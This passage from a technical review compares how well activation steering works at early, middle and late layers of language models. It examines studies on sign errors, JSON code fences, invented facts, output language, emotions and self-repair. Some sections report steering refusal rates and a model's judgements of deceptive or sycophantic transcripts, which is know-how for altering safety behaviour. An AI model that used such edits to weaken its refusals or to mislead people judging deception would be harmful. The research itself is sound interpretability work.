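Agarwal and colleagues describe the edit as removing minus, which fits Qwen and Gemma better than Llama. On determinants, the edit also flipped 29 of Llama's 68 wrong plus signs. When an amplifier pushes towards plus, m · d is negative, so subtracting three times that amount turns the push towards minus instead. In Llama the edit therefore works against whichever sign the layer pushes towards. None of the 72 correct plus signs flipped, presumably because Llama favoured them by a wider margin than the wrong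 ones.

The test also covers only one token in replayed text. Agarwal and colleagues checked which sign the model gave the higher probability at that token, and did not measure at scale whether it then reached the right answer. They tried letting the models continue, but full solutions ran to about 4,000 characters, and at high doses they often ended without a readable answer. A small sample of continuations agreed with the main result.

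### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4 has the latest peaks of the five models on determinants, but the edit flipped only 6 of its 173 wrong minus signs on that task and 4 of 108 on integration by parts. Agarwal and colleagues predicted this failure before scoring the held-out data and named their paper, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, after it.

The size of the margin explains most of the result. In Phi-4's determinant errors, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to 1. The edit cut that lead by 8.8 logits on average, about twice the 4.5-logit cut that flipped 35% of wrong minus signs in Llama. In Mistral the average cut was only 0.7 logits, but 34% flipped because many of the margins were small. As the logit arithmetic implies, a flip depends on the size of the cut relative to the margin, and the depth of the peak doesn't indicate the margin.

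Phi-4 also spreads the writing over about 15 late layers, so editing two of them leaves most of the push in place. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the contributions of the 15 MLPs that added most to the lead, the lead fell by only 1.3 logits. In the other models, removing several layers together usually did more. For instance, in Llama on integration by parts, removing the sign component from layer 79 alone cut the lead by 3.5 logits, and removing it from five layers cut the lead by 7.1. Removing it from five random layers cut the lead by an average of 0.3. In Phi-4, removing random sets of five layers did more damage on determinants than removing the five the analysis had picked. The lens shows a late peak in Phi-4, but the removal tests don't confirm that the chosen layers produce it.

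Larger doses help only partly. Agarwal and colleagues flipped only about half of Phi-4's errors even when they adjusted the dose to each case. Their figures don't support their suggestion that subtraction works on stamps while amplifiers resist it. Llama has the clearest amplifier and one of the highest flip rates, while Qwen has the clearest stamps and the lowest flip rates apart from Phi-4's. The margin is a better predictor of where steering works than this distinction.

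### Removing a code fence

A choice of output format suits the argument for late layers better than a sign does, because the content can stay the same whichever format the model picks. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied one such choice in Gemma 2-2B-it, which has 26 layers. When asked for an answer in JSON, a data format that opens with a curly bracket, the model always wrapped the answer in a code fence, a line of three backticks before and after. The logit lens showed the bracket and the backticks competing at layers 20 to 25 (relative depth 0.80 to 1.0).

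They subtracted the unembedding row for the backticks from the row for the bracket, scaled the difference to length 1, and added α times this vector at all six of those layers while the model wrote. The fence always appeared with α below 2.5 and never with α above 3.5. At 3.5, the model produced valid JSON with the right answer on every query, and the added vector was only 0.6% as long as the stream. None of 100 random directions of the same size removed the fence, nor did any of 10 directions built from unrelated token pairs.

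Adding this vector at the last layer necessarily raises the bracket's score relative to the backticks', so its success there follows from the arithmetic. It is more informative that a small push was enough and that the answers were preserved. Both findings are consistent with the bracket and the backticks being almost equally likely as the first token. Once the model has opened with a bracket, plain JSON is the most likely continuation, so changing the first token changes the format of the whole response. However, the answers were easy to preserve because the 32 queries were sums such as 73 + 28.

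The edit acted on six layers, so it is not evidence that one layer would have been enough. If the layers in between passed each addition along unchanged, the additions would total about six times the size of one. A single larger addition at layer 25 might work as well, but Galeone and colleagues don't report trying it. Telling the model not to use a fence also worked every time, so the experiment demonstrates control but doesn't offer a better way to get clean JSON.

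Another experiment in the paper replaced the model's states at layers 20 to 25 with states from a run that produced clean JSON, and the code fence disappeared in all ten trials. The paper interprets this as a sign that format is an overlay on content. But the replacement included the last layer, whose state alone determines the next token. Copying that state necessarily copied the opening token, regardless of which layers had determined the choice.

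### Invented facts are harder

Galeone and colleagues then tried the same approach on questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Gemma 2-2B-it often answers such questions as though the subject were real. From layer 5 onwards (relative depth 0.20), a linear probe scored all 50 invented subjects above all 50 real ones (AUC 1.0). The probe may partly detect odd names, since the length of the name's input vector alone classified 83% of the subjects correctly. Still, one attention head also separated obscure real subjects from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the model represents how familiar a subject is.

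That information was a poor basis for steering. The difference-of-means vector separated invented from real subjects perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often and invent more. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature that fires on unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, didn't make the model decline more often, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two groups.

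Directions built from the output matrix did better. One raised cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" against confident ones such as "The". Added at layers 20 to 25 with α = 15, over four times the dose that removed the fence, it cut the rate of invented answers from about 70 to 40% and caused no refusals on the 50 real questions. Galeone and colleagues then tilted this direction by 15 degrees towards one that raises words such as "No" and "cannot", and tested it on new questions:

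| Questions | Declined without steering | Declined with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible but invented facts (30) | 13% | 60% |
| Real facts (55) | 0% | 2% (one question) |

The vector gives partial control, over how the answer opens. The model could already decline, and the vector made it more likely to start that way. The vector applied the same push to every question, so the difference between invented and real subjects has to come from how strongly the model already favoured answering over declining. It presumably still answered real questions because the correct opening was far more likely than a refusal. The edit works only if the model already favours its invented answers less strongly than its true ones.

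The results also vary between models. The tilted direction worked on Qwen 2.5-1.5B in a test with 15 invented and 15 real questions, while Llama 3.2-1B declined every invented question without steering. The edit had little effect on Gemma 2-9B-it. Most of these samples are small, and the comparison that suggested a 15-degree tilt used only 20 questions of each kind, too few to tell one angle from another.

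### Forcing the output language

The choice of language affects every word of an answer, so steering it tests whether a late edit can keep a long text consistent. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures language steering with 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. The experimenters ask a question in one language and steer the model to answer in another. A classifier checks the language of the answer, and a second model rates the answer's relevance and coherence. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two results, which is low if either is low.

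For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best method added the difference in mean activations between languages at layer 20 of 32, with α = 5. It scored 84.5 on average, compared with 67.7 for an English instruction to answer in the target language. Steering produced the right language 84% of the time, compared with 55% for the instruction, but its answers were slightly less relevant. The method worked poorly for Tibetan and Maltese, which scored below 20.

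The effect of the dose depended on the layer. At early layers, α = 1 was enough for a score above 80, but α = 5 badly damaged coherence. Later layers needed larger doses, and the relevance of the answers stayed stable even at high doses. *CLaS-Bench* concludes that later layers represent language in a more modular way, so an edit can change the language without disturbing the rest.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The benchmark states α in raw units, so a vector of length 5 may be much smaller relative to the residual stream at layer 28 than at layer 4. A relatively smaller vector would change the language less and do less harm. The rater is also told to ignore the answer's language when scoring relevance, so an edit that does nothing scores well. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the other model tested, one method produced the right language only 4% of the time and still scored 94 for relevance.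 Stable relevance at late layers is therefore good evidence only where the language has changed.

The chosen layer, layer 20 of 32, has a relative depth of 0.65, which makes it a middle layer by the measure used here, not a late one. In Aya-Expanse-8B, which also has 32 layers, the best setting was layer 4 (0.13). *CLaS-Bench* found that the languages' vectors in Llama were most distinct at layers 22 to 32, so the layers that best separated the languages were not the best for switching between them.

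*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) also needed larger doses at later layers of Llama 2, but it got better translations from earlier edits. The paper's explanation is that after an early edit, the later layers can still improve the wording. In one example from layer 27 of the 32-layer model (relative depth 0.87), the translation dropped the clause "even if the prices are higher", which runs against the claim that a late edit preserves the content.

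*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) steered every layer of a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, then left one layer at a time unsteered. Performance fell most when that layer was 1 or 2, and the next largest drops came from layers 22 to 27 (relative depth 0.81 to 1.0). The middle layers mattered least, possibly because the model reasons there in a form close to English whatever language it is writing.

The best layer may depend more on the model than on any general rule. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-2B best at layers 17 to 23, which it describes as late-middle, and found that Llama-3.2-1B responded across its early and middle layers. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes choosing the layer where the structure that languages share is balanced with the information that distinguishes them. By that criterion, a layer near the output can be too late because the shared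 structure has weakened.

### Form and content

The experiments with fences and invented facts suggest that a fixed late vector, like the fixed logit shift that Cohen and colleagues studied, is better suited to controlling an output's form than its content. Form covers choices that leave the substance of an answer the same, such as whether to use a code fence or which language to write in. Content is what the answer claims, and the right claims depend on the question.

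*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) offers evidence that a network can separate form from content, though the experiment removed parts of the model instead of steering it. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When the experimenters switched off late experts that served particular languages, the model often finished the task but slipped into English or a related language. Accuracy on school maths problems hardly changed for widely used languages (88.1% compared with 88.4%), but it fell from 69.8% to 46.4% for languages with little training data, so the change in form left content largely intact only in the widely used languages.

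Writing the correct sign involves both an output choice and a calculation. A late edit can make the model write a minus sign as easily as a code fence, because the choice is between two tokens that are both ready. But the correct sign depends on the calculation, which the edit could not control. More exactly, a late edit can select among outputs the model has already prepared, but the reason to prefer one has to come from earlier layers or from the experimenter.

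The evidence for late control is therefore stronger for format and signs than for output language, where the best single layer is often earlier. In all three cases, the experimenter can list the alternatives in advance and see from the text which one the model picked. Traits such as flattery or caution are different, because no single token expresses them and the words that do change with the conversation.

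## The case for middle layers: an edit needs layers after it

The argument for editing in the middle of the network is that later layers can adapt the edit to the context. A joyful reply depends on more than any single token. In a cheerful description of a night market, for example, the tone depends on which details the model picks and how it describes them, and the right words change with every prompt. Adding a fixed bias to the logits can make "wonderful" more likely everywhere, but it can't fit the description to the scene. An edit in a middle layer changes a general property of the model's state, and the layers after it turn that change into different words at each position.

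On this argument, the steered layer must be late enough for the model to have formed the concept as a consistent direction, and early enough to leave layers that can act on it. Steering should therefore be weak at both ends of the network and strongest somewhere between. A linear probe requires only that the concept has formed, so the layer where a probe works best may be a poor place to steer.

### Steering emotions in three models

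Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this on three models that accept text, sound and images. They collected 375 samples, 25 for each combination of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) and three kinds of input. To measure how well emotion could be read from each layer, they trained probes on the audio or image samples and tested them on the text samples. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, these probes were right about 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

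To build each steering vector, they took the difference of means between an emotion's samples and neutral ones at each layer, removed the two directions along which all the samples varied most, and scaled the result to length 1. While the model wrote, they added this vector at 12% of the length of the current state, so the relative strength of steering was the same at every layer, which is rare in comparisons across depth. They measured the effect of steering as the rise in the average probability that an emotion classifier gave the target emotion in replies to neutral prompts.

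The main experiment steered each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni on its own. It tested three emotions at two strengths, with 100 replies for each setting, or 16,800 in all. Steering did almost nothing at layers 0 to 5 (relative depth 0 to 0.19) or 25 to 27 (0.93 to 1.0). At the 12% strength, joy rose most at layer 18 (0.67), by 19.4 percentage points, anger at layer 17 (0.63), by 7.9 points, and sadness at layer 20 (0.74), by 4.0 points.

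Wang and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer scan on the other two models. The table gives the best layers, with relative depth in brackets. The last column shows how closely the reading and steering curves rise and fall together across layers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.0) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
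| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The reading peaks spread across most of the network, while the steering peaks fall between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues call this steering band an architectural invariant, which is a lot to conclude from three models. Three depths picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM also adds little support, because it hardly responded to steering, so its best layer may be best by chance. Even when Wang and colleagues edited four of its layers together, joy rose by only 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 12.2.

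### What the 26-fold gap compares

The paper's headline figure is that steering in the middle of Qwen2.5-Omni works about 26 times better than steering at the layer that reads best. It comes from a separate comparison on 30 prompts, all at the 12% dose:

| Layers edited | Relative depth | Rise in joy (points) | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.37 to 0.81 | 54.9 | 39.3 to 69.3 | −9.8 |
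| 18 | 0.67 | 15.2 | −0.4 to 31.3 | −6.7 |
| 27 | 1.0 | 2.1 | −7.8 to 12.8 | 1.9 |

The ratio of 54.9 to 2.1 is about 26, but the first row edits four layers and the last edits one, so the comparison changes the number of edits and the total dose as well as the depth. With one layer in each case, the ratio is about 7. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the single-layer result but still argue that position causes the gap. However, moving the edit from layer 27 to layer 18 gained 13 percentage points, and adding the other three layers gained another 40.

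Even the ratio of 7 is unreliable, because its denominator, the rise at layer 27, is indistinguishable from zero. If that rise had been 1 point instead of 2.1 and the other results had stayed the same, the two ratios would have been 55 and 15. The interval for layer 18 also just includes zero, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that a single middle layer works.

The 28-layer sweep is better evidence because it edits one layer at a time at a matched dose and has over three times as many replies per setting. For joy in this model, it supports editing in the middle layers rather than at the end. The case is weaker for sadness and anger. When GPT-5.5 rated 150 replies written under the four-layer edit, its scores rose by 24.6 points for joy but only 2.3 for sadness and 2.4 for anger. If four edits together barely change an independent judge's ratings for those two emotions, their smaller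 single-layer peaks may partly reflect quirks of the classifier.

The joy edit left the text coherent. GPT-5.5's fluency ratings hardly changed, and accuracy on school maths problems went from 16% to 18%, which is within the noise. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 5.6 to 8.4. These checks also used the four-layer edit, so they show that the middle layers tolerate a fairly strong change, but they don't compare the middle layers with the last ones.

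The sweep also tests only one way of making vectors. Wang and colleagues averaged the states over all the tokens in each sample. Near the output, a state mostly encodes a prediction of the next token, so averages taken there may describe which words tend to follow in the samples, which does little to make a new reply joyful. The failure at layer 27 shows that this direction has no effect there at this strength, but another direction might work. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a trained vector at the last layer closed half the gap to full training.

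### How far apart reading and steering are

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering peaked at layer 20 and the probe's accuracy peaked seven layers later, but the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20. The curve is so flat after that point that a few different samples could move its peak by several layers. The robust finding is that the emotion stays readable to the end of the network while the effect of adding it disappears.

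Before running the sweep, Wang and colleagues set two criteria, either of which would be enough to conclude that reading and steering performance differ across layers: a correlation below 0.30 between the two curves, or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second. The correlations were positive, so layers that were easier to read also tended to steer better, and readability is of some use in choosing where to steer. Qwen's reading curve also measures transfer from sound and images to text. A probe for steering text would normally be trained on text, and it might peak at a different layer.

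To explain why steering fails at late layers, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the rank of the target emotion's word across the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. The word typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary up to layer 22, then jumped to the top at layer 23 (relative depth 0.85). They conclude that steering works while the emotion is stable but the output word isn't yet fixed, and that an edit at layer 27 comes too late to change the word.

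The logit arithmetic doesn't support the last step. An addition at the final layer shifts the logits whatever the model has committed to, so the edit must have failed because the shift was too small or favoured the wrong words. The timing is also too uncertain for this explanation. Wang and colleagues predicted that the steering peak would be within four layers of the commitment layer. The peak fell at layer 18, 19 or 20, depending on the strength and on how they combined the emotions, and only 19 and 20 fit the prediction.

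### A formula with two factors

Wang and colleagues turn the two conditions into a formula for how well steering should work at layer L:

score(L) = max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here p(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the index of the last layer. Steering has no effect when the accuracy is below θ, and an edit needs more than τ layers after it. The score is high only when the concept is readable and many layers remain.

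For Qwen2.5-Omni, L_max is 27, and the best fit was θ = 0.54 and τ = 0. Suppose the probe's accuracy is 0.55 at layer 16, 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.61 at layer 25. The scores are then:

- layer 16: 0.01 × 11 = 0.11
- layer 20: 0.06 × 7 = 0.42
- layer 25: 0.07 × 2 = 0.14

Layer 20 wins although layer 25 reads slightly better, because the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the lost layers.

With the real accuracies, the fitted formula put the peak at layer 20, where Wang and colleagues had measured it. For Phi-4-Multimodal, it predicted layer 16 and the measured peak was layer 15. For MiniCPM, it predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19.

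The two successes are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues chose two values, θ and τ, for each model to match a single peak. The fitted values also differ widely between models. For Phi-4-Multimodal, τ is 14, so the formula predicts no effect from layer 17 onwards (relative depth 0.55). Yet the four-layer edit that raised joy by 41.5 points in that model included layers 20 and 24. A more convincing test would fix θ and τ on some models and predict the peak on others.

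No choice of θ and τ would have made the formula predict the best layer for steering MiniCPM. After the layer where the probe is most accurate, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so neither factor can exceed its value at that layer. The formula can therefore never favour a later layer, but MiniCPM steered best nine layers after the probe's peak. Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a point in each architecture before which edits don't take effect, and leave open how to measure it.

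The formula also gives the last layer of every model a score of zero, because no layers follow it. But Wu and colleagues switched the model's choice between tools for most pairs by editing that layer. Since the formula can't apply to a choice between two outputs that are both already available, at best it describes behaviours like joy, which later layers have to turn into words.

### Other comparisons by depth

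Several other studies compare edits at different depths, but few match the dose, and they don't all test the same thing.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in all positions in parallel over many steps. In MDLM, a small model with 12 layers, they steered sentiment through sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish positive from negative film reviews. They edited three neighbouring layers at a time and compared four of these windows. The swing for each window is the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest steering in each direction.

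| Layers edited | Relative depth | Swing (points) | Highest perplexity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 0.45 to 0.64 | 74.2 | 51 | 82.7 to 84.0% |
| 7 to 9 | 0.64 to 0.82 | 70.3 | 49 | 84.0 to 84.7% |
| 8 to 10 | 0.73 to 0.91 | 62.1 | 46 | 84.0 to 84.7% |
| 9 to 11 | 0.82 to 1.0 | 59.8 | 43 | 84.0 to 84.4% |

Steering weakened as the window moved later, but the last three layers still kept about four fifths of the effect. Zhou and colleagues used the same coefficients for every window without scaling them to the norm of the residual stream, so the later edits may have been smaller relative to the stream. The later windows also raised perplexity less, which fits that explanation. Larger coefficients at layers 9 to 11 might have recovered some of the lost effect. The experiment also started at layer 5, so it shows a decline towards the output but can't locate a peak.

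Zhou and colleagues describe a stark separation between reading and steering, because the layers with the most accurate probes steered worst. The accuracies in the table differ by at most two points, so the curve is flat, as in Qwen2.5-Omni. Late edits can also have more effect in a diffusion model. When an edit changes a word at one step, every layer processes that word at the next step, while the model is still filling in the words around it, so the small loss at late layers may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

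Late-layer features can still change Gemma 2's behaviour, although the model is sometimes cited as a case where steering stops working near the output. *Look Before You Steer* searched for the smallest coefficient at which each sparse-autoencoder feature raised the refusal rate by 10 points. In the 26-layer model, 12 of 100 features never reached this threshold at layer 20 (relative depth 0.80), and 27 never did at layer 22 (0.88). At layer 24 (0.96, or 92% as the paper counts it), the text became too incoherent to score reliably. In the 42-layer model, the share that never reached the threshold rose from 3% at layer 20 (0.49) to 46% at layer 36 (0.88). Even those features changed behaviour when pushed hard in the opposite direction.

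The paper attributes the collapse at layer 24 to the longer vectors added there, but the stream is longer there by the same factor. The added vector was therefore the same fraction of the stream at both layers, or a smaller fraction at layer 24 if, as the paper's formula implies, the vector didn't grow with the stream. The fraction isn't larger at layer 24 in either case, so the cause of the collapse remains unclear. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features reached the threshold at both layer 15 and layer 23 of 32 (relative depths 0.48 and 0.74), with the same median coefficient. So steering doesn't get steadily harder with depth in every model.

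*What's in a Name?* seems to provide a sharper contrast. It gave OLMo-3-7B invented drug names such as "dimicillin" and asked what the drug was, with an antibiotic and "non-existent drug" among the options. At each of the 32 layers, it trained a direction at the last token of the name to switch the model between these two answers. Steering at layer 8 (relative depth 0.26) flipped most clear-cut answers in both directions, including 84% of those that had strongly favoured the drug class. Layer 10 (0.32) gave similar results, while layer 23 (0.74) did almost nothing.

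The study steered all three layers with the same range of coefficients, and a given coefficient may be a smaller fraction of the stream at layer 23. But the experiment that trained the directions largely avoids this problem. It used pairs of prompts with opposite answers and replaced one state's component along the direction with the other's, so the size of the change came from a difference that occurs at that layer. These swaps worked best at layers 7 to 10 and stopped working after layer 17 (0.55), so too small a coefficient is unlikely to explain why layer 23 failed.

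A better explanation is that the model had already used the information at that position. In Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a medical model, the experimenters replaced the state at one token with the state from a prompt whose drug name had a real ending. At the last token of the name, the replacement had its largest effect at layer 4 of 28 (relative depth 0.15), where it raised the probability of the matching answer by 18 points. At the last token of the prompt, the largest effect was 27 points, at layer 25 (0.93). Replacing a late state there partly copies the answer, so this doesn't show that a steering vector would work. It does show that a late edit can change the answer at another position, even though it fails at the drug's name. All three layers in the steering test are middle layers by relative depth, so only the swaps and replacements, which cover every layer, compare middle layers with late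 ones.

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing tool that finds the main ways in which a model's drafts differ and turns each into a style slider, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". To choose a layer in Qwen3.5-4B, they tried layers 12, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 25 on four writing tasks. They used Llama-3-8B to judge whether the two ends of each slider differed as labelled and whether the text stayed fluent and on task. Layers 18 to 24, which they describe as mid-to-late, gave the best balance between these two criteria, and they chose layer 21.

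Mallavarapu and Gu scaled the steering vector to the stream, so its relative length was the same at each layer. At the end of a slider's range, the vector was 1.5 times as long as the stream, over twelve times the ratio that Wang and colleagues used. The sweep tested only that strength, and a layer that produced unstable text might have worked well with a shorter vector. The tool also found new directions at each layer, so the sweep didn't always compare the same sliders. The sweep was enough to choose a setting for a prototype, but it can't show that steering style requires a middle layer.

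*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a separate vector at each layer. Training sets a vector's length as well as its direction, so this evidence is the least affected by dose. In both models, the best single layer was a middle one, and it beat the penultimate layer by more in Llama than in Qwen. So for maths reasoning, middle layers have an advantage that a better dose can't remove.

### How to choose a layer

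The most direct method is a full sweep, which steers at every layer and measures the behaviour, but it also takes the most compute. Wang and colleagues' sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni required up to 1.3 million tokens, with replies of up to 80 tokens each. The result applies only to the model, vector-making method and doses tested, and changing any of these can move the peak to a different layer.

Luck can make the winning layer look much better than it is, and Raj uses fresh questions to guard against this. Suppose all 28 layers had the same true effect, and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points. The highest measurement would then be about 10 points too high on average. Wang and colleagues measured a rise in joy of 19.4 points at layer 18 in the sweep and 15.2 in their other comparison. A lower second figure is what we would expect if luck had raised the first, but the difference is well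 within the noise.

A coarse sweep takes far less compute. Mallavarapu and Gu compared six layers using 144 steered drafts, with three sliders on each of four tasks. A sweep like this can find a usable range of layers but not a precise peak. When several neighbouring layers work about equally well, the range is usually enough, and a layer inside it is a safer choice than the one that happened to score highest.

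Measuring probe accuracy takes even less computation because it needs no steered text. The model processes each example once, which yields the states for all layers, and training a linear probe on them takes little computation. Wang and colleagues had only 375 examples to process. But in all three of their models, the layer with the highest probe accuracy was 7 to 10 layers away from the layer where steering worked best. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering at the layer with the highest accuracy would have lost almost the entire effect.

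One fix is to pick the earliest layer where the probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy, since that leaves more layers for the edit to act through. This rule selects layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, where measured steering was strongest. It fails in MDLM because it selects layer 0, where the probe's accuracy was 80.9%, already more than 95% of its best score of 84.7%. It also fails in MiniCPM, because it can't select any layer later than 10. Probes are more useful for ruling out layers where the concept is hard to read than for ranking the rest.

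*TopoSteer* scores layers geometrically, using a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects a group of points with the smallest total length. Such a tree can show whether a layer separates two kinds of request. Suppose each state is a single number and that, at one layer, two requests of one kind give 1 and 2, while two of another kind give 6 and 7. The tree links 1 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 7, with lengths 1, 4 and 1, and the long link marks the gap between the two kinds. At another layer, the first kind gives 1 and 4 and the second gives 3 and 6. The tree now links 1 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 6, with lengths 2, 1 and 2. No link is much longer than the others, and every link joins requests of different kinds.

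Building a tree requires only the distances between recorded states. For 200 examples, that is 19,900 distances at each layer, which takes far less computation than generating text. But like a probe, a tree describes how the states are arranged at one layer, not what later layers will do with an edit. A layer near the output can separate two groups perfectly and still be a poor place to steer, as layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni nearly was. A spanning-tree score can therefore suggest candidate layers, but confirming them requires steering.

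*Look Before You Steer* offers a measure that requires no runs, but it ranks features within a layer, not the layers themselves. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing 2 units along one also pushes 1 unit along the other. Steering along a feature in a crowded neighbourhood therefore also pushes along related features, and tends to need a smaller coefficient. In the smaller Gemma model, the rank correlation between crowding and the coefficient needed was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, but close to zero at layer 24. So the measure may help choose a feature once the layer is fixed, except very near the output.

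The easiest option is to use a default depth. Wang and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.75, although their peak for Phi-4-Multimodal, at 0.48, falls just outside that range. Results from other experiments vary more. The best layers for maths in Qwen (0.59) and for switching languages in Llama (0.65) fall within the range, but those for maths in Llama (0.29), languages in Aya-Expanse (0.13), drug names in OLMo (0.26) and weddings in GPT-2-XL (0.13) come earlier. A layer just past the middle is a reasonable first guess for a trait like joy, but a sweep should include earlier layers too.

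## The case against any single layer: control is spread out

The case against any single layer is that several layers contribute to a behaviour, whereas the arguments for late and for middle layers both assume that there is one best layer to edit. If several layers contribute, editing one leaves the others promoting the original behaviour. Later layers may also undo the edit, and the layer that works best for one prompt may fail for another. If so, the layer with the best average result in a sweep is only a compromise, and it would be better to steer several layers or choose a layer for each prompt.

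### Later layers can undo an edit

Researchers first noticed self-repair when they removed parts of a model and it kept working. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how the 12-layer version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few attention heads in the later layers copy the name to the output. When the researchers switched those heads off, other heads that had contributed little began copying the name instead, and the model did the task almost as well as before.

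McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues saw the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model and named it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer partly made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that trains a network to cope with missing parts by randomly switching some off during training.

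Those experiments removed something, whereas steering adds a vector to the residual stream. Layers only add to that stream, so a later layer can cancel the vector only by adding roughly its opposite.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, came across what looked like this kind of cancellation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They gave the model short stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy or sad the story was, from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's state at the end of the sentence, before it had seen the question, and then used the probe's direction for happiness as a steering vector.

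Adding the vector at layer 8 alone (relative depth 0.26) didn't change the ratings. Probes at layers throughout the network showed that the happiness reading rose at the edited layer but returned to normal within a few layers. Steering layers 7 to 14 together (0.23 to 0.45) made the change last to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but their probes can't confirm it. Each layer's probe measures a different direction, so a later reading can return to normal while the added vector is still in the residual stream. Steering eight layers also adds far more in total than steering one, and a single edit of that total size might have lasted too.

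The fading also depended on the kind of vector. Difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer and affected other emotions less than the probe directions did, though their largest effect on the target emotion was smaller. A local edit therefore doesn't always fade. The probe direction's effect may have faded because later layers hardly use that direction, even though it predicts the rating.

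A more direct check is to subtract the unsteered state from the steered one at each layer and measure how closely the difference still points along the added vector. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, did this with a vector for a terse style in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers. The cosine similarity was 0.62 at layer 12, where the vector was added (relative depth 0.52), 0.42 at layer 17 (0.74) and 0.18 at layer 23 (1.0). The similarity would fall like this if later layers cancelled the change, but also if they turned a general change into specific words, so it can't distinguish the two on its own.

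Zhao compared steering at one layer with steering at several while keeping the total strength the same, which few studies do. Replies averaged 199 characters without steering, 177 with the whole vector applied at layer 12, and 160 with it spread over layer 12 and the layers after it. This suggests that spreading an edit can help even when its total strength stays the same. But the result comes from a single very small model, and layer 12 was chosen as the midpoint rather than through a search, so a better single layer might have shortened replies as much. Vectors for other styles, such as honesty, had nearly the same effect on the paper's measure of style, so the vector was not specific to terseness.

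Self-repair needs layers after the edit, so it is a stronger objection to editing a single early or middle layer than a late one. If the edit is at the last layer, no later layer can write an opposing vector. The edit in the belief-space experiment was a quarter of the way up the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about control near the output.

### Steering a window of five layers

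In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered a block of neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the start. They studied three properties of a conversation: whether the assistant is deceptive, whether it is sycophantic, and whether the stakes are high. They chose the layers using the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which measures how much steering changes the model's own judgement of a transcript.

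They showed the model a transcript in which, for example, the assistant was honest, then asked whether the assistant was being deceptive. From the probability of "YES" they subtracted the probability of "NO" to get a score D. They averaged D over transcripts without the behaviour (D_off), transcripts with it (D_on), and transcripts without it whose tokens they had steered towards it (D_steered). Then:

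NIE = (D_steered − D_off) / (D_on − D_off)

Suppose honest transcripts score −0.8 and deceptive ones 0.4. If steering raises the honest ones to −0.2, the NIE is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, so the edit has moved the model's judgement of them halfway to its normal judgement of deceptive ones. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it moved the judgement all the way.

Bajwa and Poesio measured the NIE for each layer alone, using a difference-of-means vector just long enough to move the average state without the behaviour onto the average state with it. The effect was spread over neighbouring layers rather than concentrated in one, so they picked the block of five consecutive layers whose separate NIEs had the highest sum. For deception these were layers 11 to 15 (relative depth 0.35 to 0.48), and for the other two properties layers 6 to 10 (0.19 to 0.32).

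That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a vector added at layer 7 is still in the residual stream at layer 8. Editing either layer makes nearly the same change, so neighbouring layers should score alike even if one edit is enough. A broad peak in a sweep of single layers therefore shows that several layers would each work, but not that they must be edited together. Showing that would require comparing the block with its best single layer at the same total dose, which Bajwa and Poesio don't report. At their standard setting, the first edit already covers the full distance between the two averages, and each of the other four adds another full-sized step.

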